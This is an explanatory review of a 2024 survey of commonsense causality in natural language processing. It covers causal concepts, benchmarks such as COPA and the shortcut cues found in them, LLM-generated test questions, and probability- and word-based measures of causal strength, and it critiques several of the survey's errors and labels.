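# The 2024 survey of commonsense causality by Shaobo Cui, Zhijing Jin, Bernhard Schölkopf and Boi Faltings

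## What is commonsense causality, and what did the survey set out to do?

Commonsense causality is ordinary people's intuitive knowledge of which events, facts or states help bring about others. Most adults know, for example, that rain makes roads slippery and that eating too much leads to weight gain. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, want programs to draw the same everyday conclusions. Today those programs are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and answer prompts in words. The survey, *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2024), reviews more than 200 papers on the subject.

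The survey defines a cause broadly, as any event, fact, process, state or object that contributes to its effect. A rainy morning therefore counts as a cause of traffic congestion, even though commuters also contributed to it. Courts use a similarly loose notion. The survey quotes the British judge Lord Reid, who held in *Stapley v Gypsum Mines* that any valid scientific theory of causation was "quite irrelevant" to legal liability for an accident, and that judges had to apply common sense to the facts of each case.

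Cui and colleagues take common sense to be widely accepted knowledge that helps most people understand the world. They exclude specialist knowledge, personal experience and counterintuitive facts. Specialist knowledge, such as an advanced mathematical theory or a legal principle, takes training to acquire. Personal experience does not generalise, so one person feeling sleepy after drinking milk does not show that milk makes people sleepy. Counterintuitive facts are excluded only while people find them counterintuitive. The example given is the Earth's motion around the Sun, which they call counterintuitive "before the 14th century". The date is wrong, since Copernicus published the heliocentric theory in 1543, but common sense does change over time. For example, the need for light once led people to use candles, and in most places it no longer does.

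The survey does not keep to this boundary consistently. Its list of benchmarks (sets of examples or questions with agreed answers, used to test or train models) includes BioCause, a collection of 851 causal relations from 19 biomedical journal articles on infectious disease, which few people would call common knowledge. One of the survey's stock examples, "Smoking leads to lung cancer", became common sense only after specialists had established it.

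### Plausibility, truth and size

A causal claim raises three separate questions: whether it sounds plausible, whether it is true, and how large the effect is. The survey sometimes conflates the first two. Its appendix describes the usual test of causal reasoning as picking the more *plausible* of two causes or effects, while its main text describes the same kind of reasoning as separating *true* cause-effect relationships from erroneous ones.

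The survey's banana peel example shows the difference. Nearly everyone finds it plausible that stepping on a peel makes a person slip. In *Frictional Coefficient under Banana Skin*, Mabuchi, Tanaka and colleagues (2012) measured the friction by pushing a shoe sole across banana skin on a linoleum panel with a force sensor underneath. The coefficient of friction (the force that resists sliding, divided by the force that presses the surfaces together) was about 0.07, far below the value for common materials and close to that of a well-lubricated surface. So the belief has a sound physical basis, at least on linoleum, but we can't tell from a friction coefficient how often people who step on a peel fall.

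Cui and colleagues give two reasons why the answer would vary. The claim doesn't say whether the peel is fresh or dried, which they call a factual uncertainty. If the road is wet or oily, the peel may not be the real cause of the fall, which they call a causal uncertainty. They class such links as empirical causality, and links that rest on established laws, such as the one between mass and gravity, as first-principle causality.

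According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Rain and Flooding*, light rain lowers speeds on American freeways by 2 to 13 percent and heavy rain by 3 to 17 percent, while wet pavement lowers speeds on arterial roads by 10 to 25 percent. The agency explains that wet pavement reduces traction and heavy rain reduces visibility, so drivers slow down and the road carries fewer vehicles with more delay. The claim is plausible and true, and the effect is moderate and depends on the road. The agency also reports that 75 percent of weather-related crashes happen on wet pavement. That figure is a share of crashes already attributed to weather and leaves out all the trips on wet roads that end without a crash, so it doesn't measure how dangerous wet roads are.

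### Confounders, interventions, colliders and counterfactuals

Ice cream sales and drownings rise and fall together because more people buy ice cream and swim in hot weather, not because ice cream causes drowning. Hot weather is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

A confounder can make one thing appear to cause another, as in this invented example. Suppose a resort has 100 hot days and 100 cool days a year, with an average of 3 drownings on a hot day and 1 on a cool day, however much ice cream people buy. Ice cream sales are high on 80 of the hot days and 20 of the cool ones. The average for high-sales days is then (80 × 3 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 2.6 drownings, and for low-sales days (20 × 3 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.4. Ice cream appears to add 1.2 drownings a day, but the difference is zero among the hot days alone and among the cool days alone.

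An *intervention* is an action that sets the supposed cause to a chosen value, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. If the mayor handed out free ice cream every day, or closed every stand, drownings would average 2 a day either way. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone makes X equal x. Causal claims are about the second probability, but everyday observation gives us the first.

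The *average treatment effect* measures the effect of an intervention as the mean of Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the outcome with the treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it. Cui and colleagues explain Y₁ and Y₀ as the outcomes of a treatment group and a control group, which is safe only if the groups are otherwise alike, as random assignment tends to make them. The resort's high-sales and low-sales days differ in other ways, so comparing them gives 1.2 when the true average effect is 0.

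The survey goes too far when it calls the relationship between a college degree and lifetime earnings "spurious" because family wealth raises both. This confounder makes the raw gap in earnings a poor estimate of what a degree adds, but the degree may still add a good deal.

A *collider* is a variable that two or more others influence, so its arrows run the opposite way from a confounder's. Suppose the resort's newspaper prints a beach story whenever ice cream sales break a record or someone drowns. The story is a collider, and a reader who knows the beach only from the newspaper will notice that the reported days without a drowning always had record sales, and may conclude that ice cream protects swimmers. An analyst should therefore adjust for a confounder but normally not for a collider. The survey defines colliders and gives examples, such as high blood pressure, which both genes and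 a salty diet can produce, but it omits this source of error.

The survey also confuses confounders with colliders in its section on future research, where it proposes to identify a confounder C of a cause X and an effect Y with the structural equation C = f(X, Y). As the survey's appendix explains, the variable on the left of such an equation depends on those on the right, so this equation makes C a collider, an effect of both X and Y.

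A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, such as "Had the stand stayed shut last Saturday, the swimmer would still have drowned." It differs from an intervention, which concerns what happens if someone acts, because it keeps what is known about a particular past case and changes one thing.

### Open-book and closed-book causality

In an appendix, Cui and colleagues divide causal tasks by the skills they require. *Open-book* causality covers tasks that need knowledge from outside the given text. In one of the survey's examples, the task is to decide whether a man broke his toe because he got a hole in his sock or because he dropped a hammer on his foot. The text does not mention that hammers are heavy, so whoever answers has to know that already.

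*Closed-book* causality covers tasks that a reader can complete from the text alone. Some test reading, such as finding the cause that a sentence states, while others test formal reasoning, as in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), which Jin co-wrote. Its dataset, Corr2Cause, has more than 200,000 items. Each gives a set of correlations and a causal claim, and the model has to decide whether the claim follows. For example, an item might state that A correlates with C, that B correlates with C, and that A and B are independent. If there are no other variables, A and B must both cause C, which makes C a collider. Because the variables are only letters, knowledge of everyday objects does not help. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which reproduces the Corr2Cause work, also presents this "pure causal reasoning" as a skill in its own right.

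The survey uses "open-book" and "closed-book" almost in reverse of their usual meanings in research on question answering, where "closed-book" means that the model gets no text and answers from memory. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) uses the term in that sense, and *NanoKnow* (2026) still does, comparing a model's answers from memory with its answers when it also has a relevant passage. The toe question, put to a model without any documents, is closed-book in that literature and open-book in the survey. The "book" is usually the text given to the model, but Cui and colleagues use it to mean everything outside that text, so they list memorisation among the skills that open-book tasks require.

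The formal tasks probably do not belong under common sense. An inference about A, B and C requires no everyday knowledge, and the survey's table of benchmarks leaves out Corr2Cause. The category is still useful as a contrast, since a model may do well on questions about toes and hammers because it has read a great deal about them.

### Who made the survey, and how

Shaobo Cui, the first author, was a doctoral student at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne. By January 2023, Cui was the contact for a student project on the topic. The project description, EPFL's *Commonsense Causal Reasoning in Natural Language Processing* (2023), criticizes existing methods because even large pretrained models pick up patterns of language more than causal relations. Cui's doctoral thesis, *Exploration of Commonsense Causality* (2025), treats causation as "a graded belief rather than a binary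 fact". People hold the belief more firmly when they learn of a supporter, which is added information that makes the causal link more credible, and less firmly when they learn of a defeater, which makes the link less credible. Cui defended the thesis in July 2025, with Antoine Bosselut and Boi Faltings, the survey's last author, as advisers.

Zhijing Jin, the second author, was then doing a joint doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zurich. Bernhard Schölkopf, the survey's third author, was Jin's main supervisor, according to ELLIS's *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin* (2025), an interview by a European network of AI researchers. Jin worked mainly on language processing and causal inference, as Jin confirmed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). Jin is now an assistant professor in Toronto, and the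 University of Toronto's *Zhijing Jin* lists two research interests, causal reasoning with LLMs and the safety of systems in which several models interact.

Two students and their supervisors wrote the survey, one pair working on everyday causal knowledge and the other on causal inference and language models. Most of the papers cited in the passage on formal causal reasoning are Jin's, but that does not show that Jin wrote the passage.

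Cui and colleagues say they fill a gap between surveys of causal inference and surveys of commonsense knowledge. Surveys of causal inference, such as the 2021 one by Liuyi Yao and colleagues, mostly deal with how to estimate effects from data. Surveys of commonsense knowledge treat causes as one topic among many, alongside things like the sizes of balls and table manners. A statement like "rain makes roads slippery" makes a causal claim but comes with no data to analyse, and Cui and colleagues found no overview devoted to such statements. Their claim to be first seems fair for commonsense and causality combined, but less fair for each subject separately. By their own account, at least four earlier surveys had covered the extraction of causal relations from text. Ernest Davis had also reviewed 139 commonsense benchmarks in 2023, while Cui and colleagues say they categorise 37.

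Cui and colleagues released the survey as a preprint in June 2024, revised it in August, and published it in November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, held that year in Miami. It fills 42 pages of the proceedings, but the main text is only eight pages long. Much of the substance, including the definition of common sense and the open-book and closed-book split, is in the appendices.

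To find papers, Cui and colleagues searched titles and abstracts from eight leading conference series for terms such as "causality", "causal reasoning", "acquisition" and "commonsense". They added papers from lists on the code-sharing site GitHub and a few from philosophy. They left out datasets on non-causal or purely logical reasoning. They do not give search dates, the number of papers they screened or a rule for settling doubtful cases, so nobody could repeat the selection exactly. They ran no experiments and report no model scores.

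The limitations that Cui and colleagues admit mostly concern coverage. They had only eight pages, so they had to choose among subtopics. They also favoured published papers over unpublished ones and gave language processing more room than linguistics, psychology or philosophy. The preference for published papers probably matters most for language models, since new results on them tend to appear as preprints months before any conference accepts them. Cui and colleagues also warn that they have probably oversimplified some theories. In one case, a formula turns a confounder into a collider, so a beginner using the survey as a handbook, which is one of its stated purposes, would learn something false.

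## How does the survey classify benchmarks, and where do their examples come from?

Cui and colleagues classify benchmarks by the kind of everyday knowledge they draw on and by how uncertain their causal links are. They distinguish four kinds of knowledge. *Physical* causality covers the material world, including chemistry and the environment. *Social* causality covers norms, intentions and reactions, as when criticism makes someone depressed. *Biological* causality covers living processes, such as a healthy diet contributing to a long life. *Temporal* causality covers sequence, since a cause must come before its effect.

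The temporal label fits poorly with the other three, because every cause precedes its effect whatever the subject. In practice, Cui and colleagues use it for datasets that record the order of events as well as their causes. In the preprint as revised in August 2024, 24 of the 39 benchmarks in the main table have an asterisk instead of any of the four labels, because they mix several kinds of knowledge. Only two have the physical label and three the biological one.

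The second classification separates first-principle from empirical causality. First-principle links are based on laws and belong to settings the survey describes as fully observed and proven, while empirical links are subject to two kinds of uncertainty.

*Factual uncertainty* comes from missing information about the situation. "Rain makes roads slippery" leaves out how hard it rained and whether the road is asphalt, gravel or cobblestones, and the truth of the claim depends on both. *Causal uncertainty* arises when the effect does not always follow the cause. For example, smoking leads to lung cancer, but some people who smoke heavily all their lives never develop it.

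This distinction is hard to maintain. If doctors knew enough about each smoker's genes and history, they could probably predict better who will fall ill, and some of the causal uncertainty would turn out to come from missing facts. The survey's appendix also lists feedback loops as a source of causal uncertainty, such as poverty limiting education, which deepens poverty. A loop complicates a causal account, but people can be quite sure that the loop exists.

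### COPA and the broken toe

Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Adrian Bejan and Andrew Gordon published the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) in 2011. According to Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, it has 1,000 questions, half for development and half for testing. Each consists of a premise and two alternatives, and the task is to pick the more plausible cause or effect, so random guessing yields 50 percent accuracy.

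The question about the broken toe, the hammer and the hole in the sock comes from COPA. Both alternatives have to do with feet, so knowing that "toe", "sock" and "foot" often occur together doesn't help much. It helps to know that a dropped hammer can break a bone, whereas a hole in a sock exerts no force. Logic alone does not settle such questions. *SemEval 2012 Task 7* (2012) explains that both alternatives are conceivable and the premise entails neither, yet people choose easily.

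*From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024) describes the wrong alternative as the hardest part of a question to write. It should have no clear causal connection with the premise, but it should relate to the premise in meaning or time. Otherwise a program could find the answer by word association. A question counted as valid only if two human judges both chose the intended answer.

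Some shortcuts remained. Researchers at Tohoku University and RIKEN in Japan documented them in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to perform simple mental tasks but was responding to its handler's involuntary cues.) In the 500 development questions, which other researchers use to train models, they counted words that appear in one alternative but not the other. The word "a" did so in 106 questions, and the alternative containing it was correct in 57.5 percent of them. The figures were 61.8 percent of 55 questions for "was" and only 38.8 percent of 85 questions for "the".

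To test whether a model could exploit such patterns, the researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on the alternatives alone. Without the premise that the man broke his toe, there is no causal basis for choosing the hammer over the sock, so a model that couldn't exploit such patterns should be right about 50 percent of the time. RoBERTa averaged 59.6 percent.

The researchers then divided the 500 test questions into 190 "easy" ones, which the model answered correctly without the premise in all three training runs, and 310 "hard" ones. Given the premises, BERT, an earlier language model, got 83.9 percent of the easy questions right but only 71.9 percent of the hard ones.

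To fix this, they wrote a mirrored version of every development question, with the same alternatives and a new premise that reverses the answer. For the toe question, the new premise is that the man hid his feet, which makes the hole in his sock the right choice. Each alternative is then correct once and wrong once, so its words alone don't predict the answer. After training on this balanced set, BERT scored between 74 and 75 percent on both easy and hard questions. The cues had therefore inflated its score on the easy questions, but they did not account for most of its ability.

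It is less clear that the rest was causal knowledge. Balancing removes the cues within the alternatives, but a model can still associate words in the premise with words in an alternative, such as "feet" with "sock".

### What the other benchmarks contain

The table gives the survey's own labels and sizes for COPA and six other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind of knowledge | Level of uncertainty | Size | Content |
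|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Mixed | Empirical | 2,000, of which 1,000 causal | A premise and two alternatives |
| e-CARE | Physical | Empirical | 21,324 | A cause, an effect and an explanation |
| GLUCOSE | Social | Empirical | 670,000 | Causal explanations of a sentence in a story |
| IfQA | Social | Empirical | 3,800 | A what-if question |
| CauseNet | Mixed | Empirical | 11 million | A cause linked to an effect |
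| CauseEffectPairs | Mixed | First-principle | 108 | Two variables, one of which causes the other |
| IHDP | Biological | First-principle | 2,000 | Home visits and infants' test scores |

The benchmark sizes are not strictly comparable. Cui and colleagues list 2,000 items for COPA, twice its number of questions, probably because they counted each premise with each of its two alternatives. They seem to have counted XCOPA, the version of COPA in 11 languages, by question, since its 11,000 items come to 1,000 per language.

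Each item in e-CARE includes a general explanation of why the cause has its effect. In an invented example, a man holds a metal spoon in a flame and burns his fingers, and the explanation is that metal conducts heat. A model that picks the right effect but cannot give the explanation may have learned only that flames and burns often occur together.

GLUCOSE deals with causes that a storyteller leaves unsaid. It explains a sentence from a short story along ten dimensions, which concern things such as events, locations and possessions. Suppose a boy's kite gets stuck in a tree and he fetches a ladder. Two possible explanations are that he wanted the kite back and that he had a ladder, even if the storyteller mentions neither.

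The questions in IfQA are counterfactual. One asks what the time difference between Los Angeles and Paris would be if Los Angeles were on the east coast of the United States. The answer is six hours instead of the usual nine, because Los Angeles would then be in the Eastern time zone. Cui and colleagues give IfQA as a typical example of social causality, but this question is about geography and arithmetic.

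CauseNet is a causal graph, a network of terms with arrows running from causes to effects. Its makers extracted the relations automatically from web pages and Wikipedia. The survey gives its precision, the share of extracted relations that are correct, as 83 percent, so about 1.9 million of the 11 million relations would be wrong. Even a correct arrow from "smoking" to "cancer" doesn't show how often the effect follows or for whom. By contrast, each item in δ-CAUSAL, a smaller dataset from Cui's group, comes with arguments for and against the causal link.

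### Three ways of collecting examples

The cheapest way to collect causal statements is to extract them from existing text. A program can search for connectives such as "because", "due to" and "as a result", or for a causal verb between two noun phrases, as in "smoking causes cancer". CausalBank contains 314 million statements extracted with such patterns from Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. Other programs learn from labelled examples which combinations of words and grammar signal a cause.

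In one passage, the survey states that the words "cause" and "accordingly" *always* indicate causality, but the caption to its list of connectives uses *usually*. "Usually" is right, because "The cause of the fire is unknown" doesn't identify any cause, and "since", which is on the list, often refers only to time, as in "she has lived here since May".

Pattern matching also misses causes that the writer leaves implicit. The survey's example is "Tom got caught in a heavy rain yesterday and worked with a fever today". Most readers will conclude that the rain led to the fever, but only the word "and" joins the two events. A program could treat "and" as a causal connective, and a longer list in the survey's appendix includes it. But the program would then also pick up many sentences that describe no causal relation, such as "Tom bought bread and milk".

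The sentence about Tom also shows a problem that the survey does not raise. Doctors usually attribute a fever to an infection, so the rain may have had little to do with it. A better extraction program would recover the cause that the writer meant or that readers would infer, but that belief may be false. False beliefs matter less for a benchmark of plausible causes than for one of true causes.

Causes and effects can also appear in separate sentences. In another of the survey's examples, someone was tired because of a paper deadline and, in the next sentence, went to sleep earlier than before. "Due to" links the deadline to the tiredness, but no connective links either of them to the early night. Cui and colleagues describe finding implicit causes either by consulting an outside knowledge base or by training a model on background knowledge. Training requires labelled examples, which are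 scarce.

The second way to collect examples is to have a large language model write them. The survey's main text describes these models as useful for generating "reliable cause-effect pairs", but its appendix warns of poor quality and hallucination, where models make things up.

Roemmele and Gordon tested how well language models write new COPA questions. They showed 11 open models three sample questions at a time and asked for a new one, with 1,000 prompts per model. At least 97 percent of each model's output had the right format. An expert then reviewed 300 questions from each model and rejected those whose intended answer was not clearly the better one, and two outside raters answered the rest. Of the 3,300 questions, 914 passed, or 28 percent. The best model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. It answered nearly all of the original COPA questions correctly, but only 46 percent of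 the questions it wrote passed.

The models failed in several ways. One wrote that a woman contracted polio because she ate ice cream. Another wrote a question about what happened after someone ate moldy bread, but the two options, vomiting and an unusual stomachache, are about equally plausible. Models that were better at answering the original COPA questions also tended to write more valid ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones would very likely do better.

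In the third method, human annotation, people label causes in existing text or write new examples themselves. Some labelling schemes ask annotators to mark the cause, the effect and the trigger word that connects them. Others distinguish between causing, enabling and preventing something, or also record the order of events. The scheme affects what annotators can find. For example, if it requires a trigger word, they can't label the sentence about Tom, which doesn't have one.

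Cui and colleagues compare the three methods in a table of star ratings for accuracy, cost, coverage and explainability, with more criteria in the appendix. They favour human annotation for quality and automatic methods for scale. The ratings are judgements. The text gives reasons for them, such as that human annotation is "self-evidently" slow, but no measurements of error rates, prices or hours.

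The general ranking is plausible, and Roemmele and Gordon's results support it for the older models. But a model could beat chance on COPA without reading the premises, even though people wrote and checked every question. A high rating for human work does not rule out this kind of flaw, because a judge who looks at one question at a time cannot see that "was" appears too often in the right answers.

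### Do the labels fit the data?

The survey's text refers to 37 benchmarks, which matches the detailed table in the appendix. The main table in the August 2024 preprint has 39 rows because it also includes CBND, a database of biological networks, and SocialIQa, a set of questions about social situations.

The first-principle category has a more serious problem, because two of its three benchmarks do not meet the survey's definition. IHDP comes from the Infant Health and Development Program and concerns the effect of home visits on infants' cognitive test scores. No law of nature determines how many points a visit adds, and the effect surely differs from child to child. CauseEffectPairs has 108 pairs of variables from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, economics and medicine, and the task is to work out which variable in each pair causes the other. These data are real-world observations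 and are therefore incomplete. Schölkopf, the survey's third author, co-wrote the 2016 paper that presented them, so the label is unlikely to result from unfamiliarity with the data.

The third benchmark, CRAFT, fits better, since its questions are about videos in which objects exert forces on one another. All three benchmarks consist of numerical variables or video, while nearly everything under "empirical" is text or a graph of words. Cui and colleagues appear to have sorted by format and then named the groups after levels of uncertainty. A reader who wants data on law-like causes would do better to check each dataset's contents than to rely on the heading.

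### The 2025 replacement

In *Uncertainty in Causality* (2025), Cui and Faltings, writing with Mouchel, note that their 2024 survey used levels of uncertainty to classify benchmarks and methods but gave no clear taxonomy or overview of ways to quantify it. The 2025 survey divides uncertainty about causes into three types and illustrates them with the example of a new drug for high blood pressure.

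*Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the data. Patients react differently to the drug even under controlled conditions, and more data will generally not change that. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge. The researchers may not know what the patients eat or how much they exercise, and they can reduce this uncertainty by collecting more data or building a better model. *Ontological* uncertainty concerns whether the causal link exists. The drug may have lowered the patients' blood pressure, or the timing may have been a coincidence, and a controlled experiment can help determine which.

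The new scheme is an improvement, mainly because it has a separate category for whether a causal link exists. The first survey used "causal uncertainty" to cover both the doubt about whether a banana peel or an oily road made someone slip and the fact that not every smoker gets cancer. The new scheme treats the slipping example as doubt about whether the link exists and the smoking example as randomness.

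The new boundaries are not firm either. Cui, Mouchel and Faltings use smoking to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, but they also list "probabilistic uncertainty", where a cause makes its effect more likely without guaranteeing it, as a form of ontological uncertainty. Smoking fits that description just as well. They accept the overlap and recommend treating the types as labels that can apply together. For example, they apply all three to the link between ice cream sales and drownings.

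In the drug example, an unrecorded change in diet is both a gap in the researchers' knowledge and a reason to doubt that the drug worked. But if the researchers assigned patients to the drug at random, they could largely settle whether it works without learning what anyone ate, so the two labels are worth keeping separate.

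## How do the reviewed methods judge a cause or measure its strength?

Cui and colleagues divide methods of causal reasoning by the kind of answer they give. *Qualitative* methods give a yes-or-no answer to questions such as whether rain causes traffic jams. *Quantitative* methods give a number, the causal strength, which should be high when the cause strongly tends to bring about the effect. The survey presents qualitative methods as bypassing uncertainty and quantitative methods as measuring it.

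Many qualitative methods use a language model as a store of causal knowledge. Cui and colleagues trace these methods through four stages: counts of words that occur together, neural networks, pretrained models such as BERT, and prompted LLMs. Other qualitative methods, which they call *neuro-symbolic*, combine a neural network with explicit rules from causal inference, the order of events or formal logic.

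### ROCK, and why it is hard to file

A language model can mistake a confounded association in text for a causal link. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *ROCK*, tried to correct for this by using the average treatment effect from causal inference. Their example asks whether entering a restaurant causes Alice to order a pizza. Entering the restaurant corresponds to a medical treatment, and ordering the pizza is the outcome. The comparison group is made up of situations like Alice's in which something other than entering the restaurant happened.

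The method has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-J, proposes events that could have come before the supposed cause, such as Alice feeling hungry.
2. A second program, PolyJuice, rewrites the cause to produce alternatives, such as Alice entering a supermarket.
3. ROCK keeps only the alternatives that are about as likely as the original cause, given the same earlier events. Zhang and colleagues call these likelihoods *temporal propensities*.
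4. ROCK estimates how probable it is that the cause happens before the effect, and subtracts the average of the same estimate for the remaining alternatives.

The estimates of temporal order come from RoBERTa, which Zhang and colleagues trained further on text from the *New York Times*. The score is

Δ = f(C, E) − average of f(A, E),

where f(C, E) is the estimated probability that C happens before E, and A stands for each alternative that survived the third step.

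To illustrate the third step, suppose f is 0.70 for the restaurant, 0.40 for a café, 0.20 for a supermarket and 0.06 for a library. Hungry people often go to the first three but rarely to a library, so ROCK drops the library. The score is 0.70 minus the average for the café and supermarket, 0.30, which gives 0.40. With the library included, the score would be 0.48, partly because people in libraries are less hungry to begin with.

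To answer a COPA question, ROCK computes Δ for both alternatives and picks the one with the higher value. Zhang and colleagues report that adjusted scores were more accurate than unadjusted ones on both COPA and GLUCOSE, so the matching seems to help. But it can only correct for confounders that GPT-J generates. ROCK also uses no observations of real people like Alice, so Δ reflects what a model has learned from text about the usual order of events, which is better evidence that a causal link is plausible than that it is real.

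A successor, *COLA* (2023), applies the same idea to a chain of events. It samples possible earlier events at several points in the chain. Its temporal predictor also trains on negative examples to learn when two events have no temporal relation.

Cui and colleagues classify ROCK and COLA as qualitative methods, although ROCK outputs a number, which becomes a yes-or-no judgement only when someone compares two scores or sets a threshold. They also write this score as a probability, P(Eᵢ → Eⱼ), but it is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative. Their table comparing qualitative and quantitative methods lists the neglect of confounders as a limitation of the qualitative ones. However, ROCK was designed to deal with confounders, and none of the measures that the survey calls quantitative adjusts for them.

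The survey covers the other two kinds of rule more briefly. A 2018 method by Qiang Ning and colleagues labels the temporal and causal relations in a text together, under the constraint that a cause must come before its effect. If the text makes clear that the road was wet before the rain began, the program can't label the rain as the cause of the wet road. The method uses integer linear programming to search for the best-scoring set of labels that breaks no constraint. Methods based on logic build general rules into the reasoning. Their conclusions are easier to explain because a person can read the rule that produced them.

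### Measures based on probability

The first group of quantitative measures is based on the idea that a cause makes its effect more probable. Suppose it rains on a quarter of mornings, and traffic jams occur on 80 percent of rainy mornings and 20 percent of dry ones. If C is rain and E is a jam, then P(E|C) = 0.8, P(E|¬C) = 0.2 and P(C) = 0.25. The overall probability of a jam is P(E) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

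The survey lists measures by three philosophers of probability, which give these results:

- Suppes: P(E|C) − P(E) = 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45
- Eells: P(E|C) − P(E|¬C) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60
- Good: log((1 − P(E|¬C)) / (1 − P(E|C))) = log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39

Suppes compares the chance of a jam on rainy mornings with the chance on all mornings, while Eells compares it with the chance on dry mornings. Suppes's score always equals Eells's multiplied by P(¬C), here 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, so it shrinks as the cause becomes more common. If it rained on 90 percent of mornings and nothing else changed, Suppes's score would fall to 0.06 while Eells's stayed at 0.60. Good compares the chances that the effect does not occur. In this example, the chance of no jam is four times as high on a dry morning as on a rainy one.

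In their 2025 survey, Cui, Mouchel and Faltings add Patricia Cheng's measure, which divides Eells's difference by 1 − P(E|¬C). For the rain example, this gives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The division allows for the fact that rain can't cause a jam on a morning that would have had one anyway.

All of these scores can be positive when there is no effect. In the resort example, ice cream sales are high on 80 of the 100 hot days and 20 of the 100 cool days. If at least one person drowns on 60 percent of hot days and 10 percent of cool days, whatever the sales, the probability of a drowning is (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.50 on high-sales days and (20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.20 on low-sales days.

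| Measure | Rain and traffic jams | Ice cream and drownings |
|---|---|---|
| Suppes | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Eells | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Good | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| True effect of ice cream | | 0 |

Cui and colleagues concede in a footnote that the probability-raising idea has difficulty with spurious regularities such as this one, and also with asymmetry. If rain makes jams more probable, then jams also make rain more probable. In the traffic example, it rained on 57 percent of the mornings with a jam and only 8 percent of those without, so Eells's formula gives jams a score of 0.49 as a cause of rain.

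A fourth entry in the survey's list is P(E|C) alone, which the survey credits to Pearl's 2009 book *Causality*. This is a poor measure of strength because it is high for any effect that happens often. For example, the probability that the sun rises after someone drinks coffee is close to 1. The measure also leaves out the distinction for which Pearl is best known, between observing a cause and intervening to set it. At the resort, P(E|C) is 0.50, but P(E|do(C)), the probability of a drowning if the mayor makes sales high every day, is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Forcing sales to be low also gives 0.35, so the true effect, which is the difference between the two, is zero. The survey's appendix defines the do-notation correctly, so the entry was probably a slip, but the 2025 survey repeats it.

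In practice, counting sentences is not enough to estimate P(E|C) from text, because people can describe the same event in countless ways. Cui and colleagues also point out that a cause has too many possible alternatives to list. ROCK's second and third steps are one attempt to choose a manageable set.

### Scores built from words

The second group of measures avoids event probabilities and works from words. The CEQ score (for Causal Explanation Quality) starts with a large collection of causal sentences and counts how often one word appears in the cause and another in the effect. For a cause word w and an effect word v, the strength is

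cs(w, v) = Count(w, v) / (Count(w) × Count(v)^α),

where the exponent α controls how much the score drops for effect words that are common everywhere. "Smoking" and "cancer" would score high, and "the" and "cancer" low. For a cause of n words and an effect of m words, CEQ adds up the strengths of all n × m word pairs and divides by n + m.

CEQ divides the total strength of all word pairs by the number of words in the two texts. The survey calls this a simple average, but an average would divide by the number of pairs. As a result, longer texts tend to score higher. If every pair has a strength of 0.1, a ten-word cause and a ten-word effect score 100 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.5. Adding ten words to the cause raises the score to 200 × 0.1 / 30 = 0.67. The score would fall only if the new words were, on average, less than half as strongly linked to the effect as the old ones.

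Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, proposed CESAR as a replacement. It uses BERT to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. If cᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of a cause word and an effect word, the score is

CS(C → E) = Σ aᵢⱼ × |cᵢ · eⱼ| / (‖cᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖).

The fraction is the absolute cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which lies between 0 and 1. The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for pairs the model has learned to treat as important, so extra words don't inflate the total.

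CESAR gives a causal strength of 0.72 for "Fire starts" and "House burns". When the cause becomes "Fire does not start", the score drops to 0.25. The words "fire" and "burns" remain closely associated, but the weights shift to other word pairs. A count of word pairs would probably miss that change. The survey classifies CESAR as a measure based on word co-occurrence, which is misleading because its embeddings and weights come from training on labelled causes and effects.

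### Supporters, defeaters and the metric test

Cui, Milikic and colleagues built δ-CAUSAL to test whether such scores respond to new information. It contains 8,080 cause-effect pairs, 11,245 supporters and 11,245 defeaters. In one example they gave to contributors, tourists throw rubbish around a scenic spot, and months later fewer tourists come. The supporter is that people don't like dirty places, and the defeater is that volunteers pick up the rubbish every day. A good measure should go up when the supporter is added to the cause and down when the defeater is added.

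Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote the pairs in ten domains, including health, politics, sports and travel. Their early pairs were repetitive (those about health often linked exercise to weight loss), so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate 200 keywords per domain as prompts for the workers. Each effect had to come months, years, decades or centuries after its cause, because a longer gap leaves more time for something to intervene. The gap is months or years in nearly nine in ten of the final items, and centuries in only 103.

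Workers then wrote a supporter and a defeater for each pair. Three other workers judged each item alongside a control question with a known answer, and the researchers threw out the votes of anyone who got the control wrong. Three graduate students in language processing then checked 200 samples and judged 94.7 percent of the pairs valid, along with 92.7 percent of the supporters and 94.5 percent of the defeaters.

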